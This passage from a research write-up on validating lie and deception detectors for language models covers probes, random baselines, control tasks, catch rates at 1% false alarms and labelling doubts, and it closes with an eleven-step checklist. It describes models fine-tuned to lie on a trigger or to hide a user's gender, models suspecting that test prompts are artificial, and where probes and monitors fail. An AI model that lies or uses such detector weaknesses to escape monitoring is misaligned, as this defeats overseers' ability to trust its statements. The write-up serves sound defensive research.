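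Comparing identical replies rules out the reply's wording as an explanation for the signal, but not the question. A text classifier could distinguish the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of question. Outside the controlled comparison, the direction also depended on the denial's wording. Its AUROC on the full set fell from 0.865 to 0.349 when the researchers removed the component that tracks wording. A better test would use the same question in both cases, for example by teaching the answer to only one of two copies of a model.

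### Random casts of characters

Random directions are a weak baseline for persona directions, because a contrast between any two groups of role-played characters may capture more of the relevant variation than a random vector does. Al Zami and colleagues therefore drew 35 unrelated roles at random, applied the same procedure to them, and repeatedly split them into groups of the original sizes. They ran this comparison only on Llama.

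Their widened persona direction, which combines the original roles with the ten new ones, averaged 0.899 over five Liars' Bench datasets, compared with 0.814 for the 97.5th percentile of the random casts. The widened direction also beat the random casts on a separate collection of lies, by 0.977 to 0.955. The contrast between honest and deceptive roles therefore matters, not just the use of role-play.

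Adding the ten roles about denying knowledge raised the average by 0.101, but in the same comparison, adding random roles to random contrasts sometimes raised it by 0.253. The improvement is therefore not good evidence that roles about denying knowledge help. The comparison may be a little too strict, though, because random contrasts start from lower scores and have more room to improve.

### The original model as a reader

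When researchers have fine-tuned a model to lie, they can also run its transcripts through the original model. If the original model's activations separate lies from honest answers as well as the fine-tuned model's do, the text contains cues that distinguish them, and the result is not evidence about the fine-tuned model's internal state.

Comparison with the original model disqualified one apparent success. On Llama models trained to lie after a trigger, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.943 for one trigger, but the original model scored 0.937 on the same transcripts. For the model that hides the user's gender, the figures were 0.861 and 0.629, which suggests that fine-tuning created the detected state. However, 0.861 is only slightly above the top of the random range, 0.824, and the same test on Mistral gave 0.440. The lies and honest answers also differ in topic, so the state could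 be a response to gender as a subject rather than knowledge of the user's gender.

A different model can also serve as the reader. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model answered yes every time. A probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964, and 0.897 on invalid conclusions that used almost exactly the same words as valid ones. A probe on another model reading the same problems reached 0.990, so a second reader can also work out whether an argument is valid. Little of the information was hidden, because the gap between the first model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" also ranked the conclusions well, at 0.887. Its answers were wrong mostly because its threshold for saying yes was far too low.

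### Lies caught at 1% false alarms

These controls don't show whether a detector is good enough to use. The table gives the share of lies that each of five detectors from Al Zami and colleagues caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, with a separate cutoff for each dataset.

| Detector | Llama | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 32% | 28% | 13% | 2% |
| Original persona direction | 34% | 8% | 13% | 2% |
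| Widened persona direction | 47% | 43% | 14% | 2% |
| Knowledge direction | 21% | 7% | 21% | 2% |
| Widened persona and knowledge directions combined | 38% | 30% | 23% | 3% |

The knowledge direction was the best of these on identical sentences in Llama but caught the fewest lies overall, so a signal can be free of one confound and still be weak. A probe with a strong signal can also miss lies because of the threshold. An instruction-pair probe scored an AUROC of 0.936 on Llama's denials of knowledge but caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's standard threshold, which is set using ordinary chat.

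An outside competition gave similar results. On eight datasets other researchers had prepared, the combined detector would have ranked 16th of 30, while a plain instruction-pair probe would have ranked 5th. The winning entry used the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

### How far the text alone goes

A probe may also find nothing that isn't plainly visible in the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a simple rule. A probe is evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats both the most common label and a classifier that counts words in the prompt:

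added information = best probe accuracy − strongest baseline accuracy

The answer varies a lot by task. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts from Gemma's responses detected sycophancy with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. On Llama, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. Villuri and colleagues found that ten simple features of a model's visible answers predicted whether the answers were correct at least as well as probes did.

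In other tests, activations clearly contained more information than text features. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tried to predict when a model's reasoning commits to deception. Activations were informative, while word counts did little better than chance. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes to catch unsafe items that safety classifiers had missed. Depending on the test, the probes caught 29–81% of these items and text features caught 7–56%, with the probes ahead by at least 21.6 percentage points in every test.

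Word counts are a weak baseline because they ignore most of what a sentence means. A probe that beats them uses more than vocabulary, but it could be detecting topic or tone. A language model that reads the transcript is a stronger baseline. In 2025 Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed judging deception probes by their "black-to-white performance boost", the improvement from giving a text-only monitor access to internals as well. *Telling FIBS* reports mixed results from direct comparisons: probes did as well or better on many tasks but didn't help an AI agent audit other models. A probe that only matches a text monitor may still be worth using because it takes little compute, but its performance is no evidence of a signal that a reader of the text would miss.

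### Labels chosen at random

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labels, so its accuracy may show what the probe can memorise instead of what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. They define

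selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, a gap, or selectivity, of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe was nearly as accurate on the real task, and its accuracy is much better evidence about the model because its selectivity is higher. Shrinking the network's hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

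High selectivity is evidence that a probe isn't memorising, but the probe may still rely on a confound. For example, activations encode the wording of a system prompt, and a simple linear probe can detect it without memorisation. Later researchers have therefore built controls for specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's reasoning would help it answer directly. Activations from early positions helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

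The equivalent control for deception would give each system prompt a random label. If a probe can learn those labels and apply them to new answers under the same prompts, it could also have reached its score on the real labels by recognising prompts. Such controls need careful interpretation, because the activations can contain the information that determines the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, which made it look like the least selective method tested, although other experiments suggested the opposite.

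### When the label is in doubt

All of these tests depend on correct labels. Smith and colleagues consider labelling the main bottleneck in research on deception detectors, because calling something strategic deception requires a claim about what the model believes and wants. A supposed lie may be a reflex, a performance, or a sincere statement by a model whose beliefs the prompt has changed.

Some evidence of performance comes from MASK, the benchmark that pressures models to lie. When Google models were asked whether MASK's system prompts resembled ones they would meet in real use, the larger, newer models mostly said no. They rated prompts from real developers as much more plausible. When asked who would write most of the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions may have made the model suspicious, so its answers don't show that it had doubts while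 responding to the prompts normally.

Another example comes from an early version of the Liars' Bench harm-pressure questions, in which a user asks for help with a bioweapon and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately frustrating the user's goal. The dataset's rule counts the wrong letter as a lie, but the model was hardly trying to deceive, since it immediately admitted what it was doing.

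Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. By contrast, models role-playing in MASK almost always stopped when simply asked to. If Gemini sincerely believes it is Qwen, it isn't lying when it says so.

The same doubt affects the AUROC of 0.171 on Gemma 4. That result is a bad failure if a lie is defined by the default assistant's beliefs, as the researchers define it. If a lie is defined by the character's beliefs, the true statement about the Earth becomes the lie, and the same scores give an AUROC of 0.829. The researchers' definition has a practical justification, since a false statement can mislead a user whatever persona produced it. But a detector trained under one definition can appear to fail when tested under the other.

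Smith and colleagues discuss several ways round the labelling problem, but none fully solves it. Detecting statements a model knows to be false avoids judging its intent but still requires evidence of what it believes. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are clear when it states a plan to deceive, but they count deception as honest when the plan is unstated, so they can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of stated plans to deceive. Researchers can fine-tune a belief into a model, but they must still check that the model holds it, which is especially hard if the model also learns to hide it. Actions offer a better check, since an agent may do something that contradicts what it says, though contradictions that arise naturally have many possible explanations.

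### A procedure for a new detector

The order below puts the cheap checks and the ones that can invalidate later results first.

1. **Define the misbehaviour.** Decide whether a character's false statement counts. Check that the model knows the truth, and change the incentive or what the listener believes to see whether the behaviour changes. Keep apparent reflexes in a separate group.
2. **List what else differs between the classes.** Include the prompt, length, format, author, likelihood and topic. Train a word-count classifier and have a language model read the transcripts. If either does as well as the detector, there is no evidence yet of an internal signal.
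3. **Randomise the labels by prompt or dataset.** If the detector learns these labels nearly as well as the real ones, simplify it or use more varied prompts.
4. **Choose the settings, then freeze the detector.** Use only the training domains to choose the layer, token and threshold. Hold out whole methods of producing the misbehaviour, and look for weights that depend on a single dataset.
5. **Give both classes the same prompt.** Place the answers under the prompt that encourages lying and then under the one that encourages honesty. A large difference between the two scores means that the detector responds to how well an answer fits its prompt.
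6. **Reverse the confounds.** Build a test set for each item on the list from step 2, and another that reverses several together. If the detector fails, add similar examples to its training data, return to step 4, and write new test sets, since the old ones have now influenced training.
7. **Match the wording.** Compare lies and honest answers that use the same sentence, if possible after the same question. For harmful requests, use harmless rewrites that keep the original form.
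8. **Compare with random alternatives.** Score 1,000 random directions on the same examples, and random versions of whatever procedure produced the detector. If the detector is the best of several candidates, pick the best of the same number of random ones too.
9. **Change the reader.** If the model learned to lie through fine-tuning, run the transcripts through the original model, and discard any test on which the original does equally well.
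10. **Check whether the model uses the signal.** Erasure and steering can test this, but a detector may still be useful if it tracks only a side effect.
11. **Report the catch rate at 1% false alarms for every domain.** Set the threshold without using the test domain's labels, and give the actual false-alarm rate there as well.
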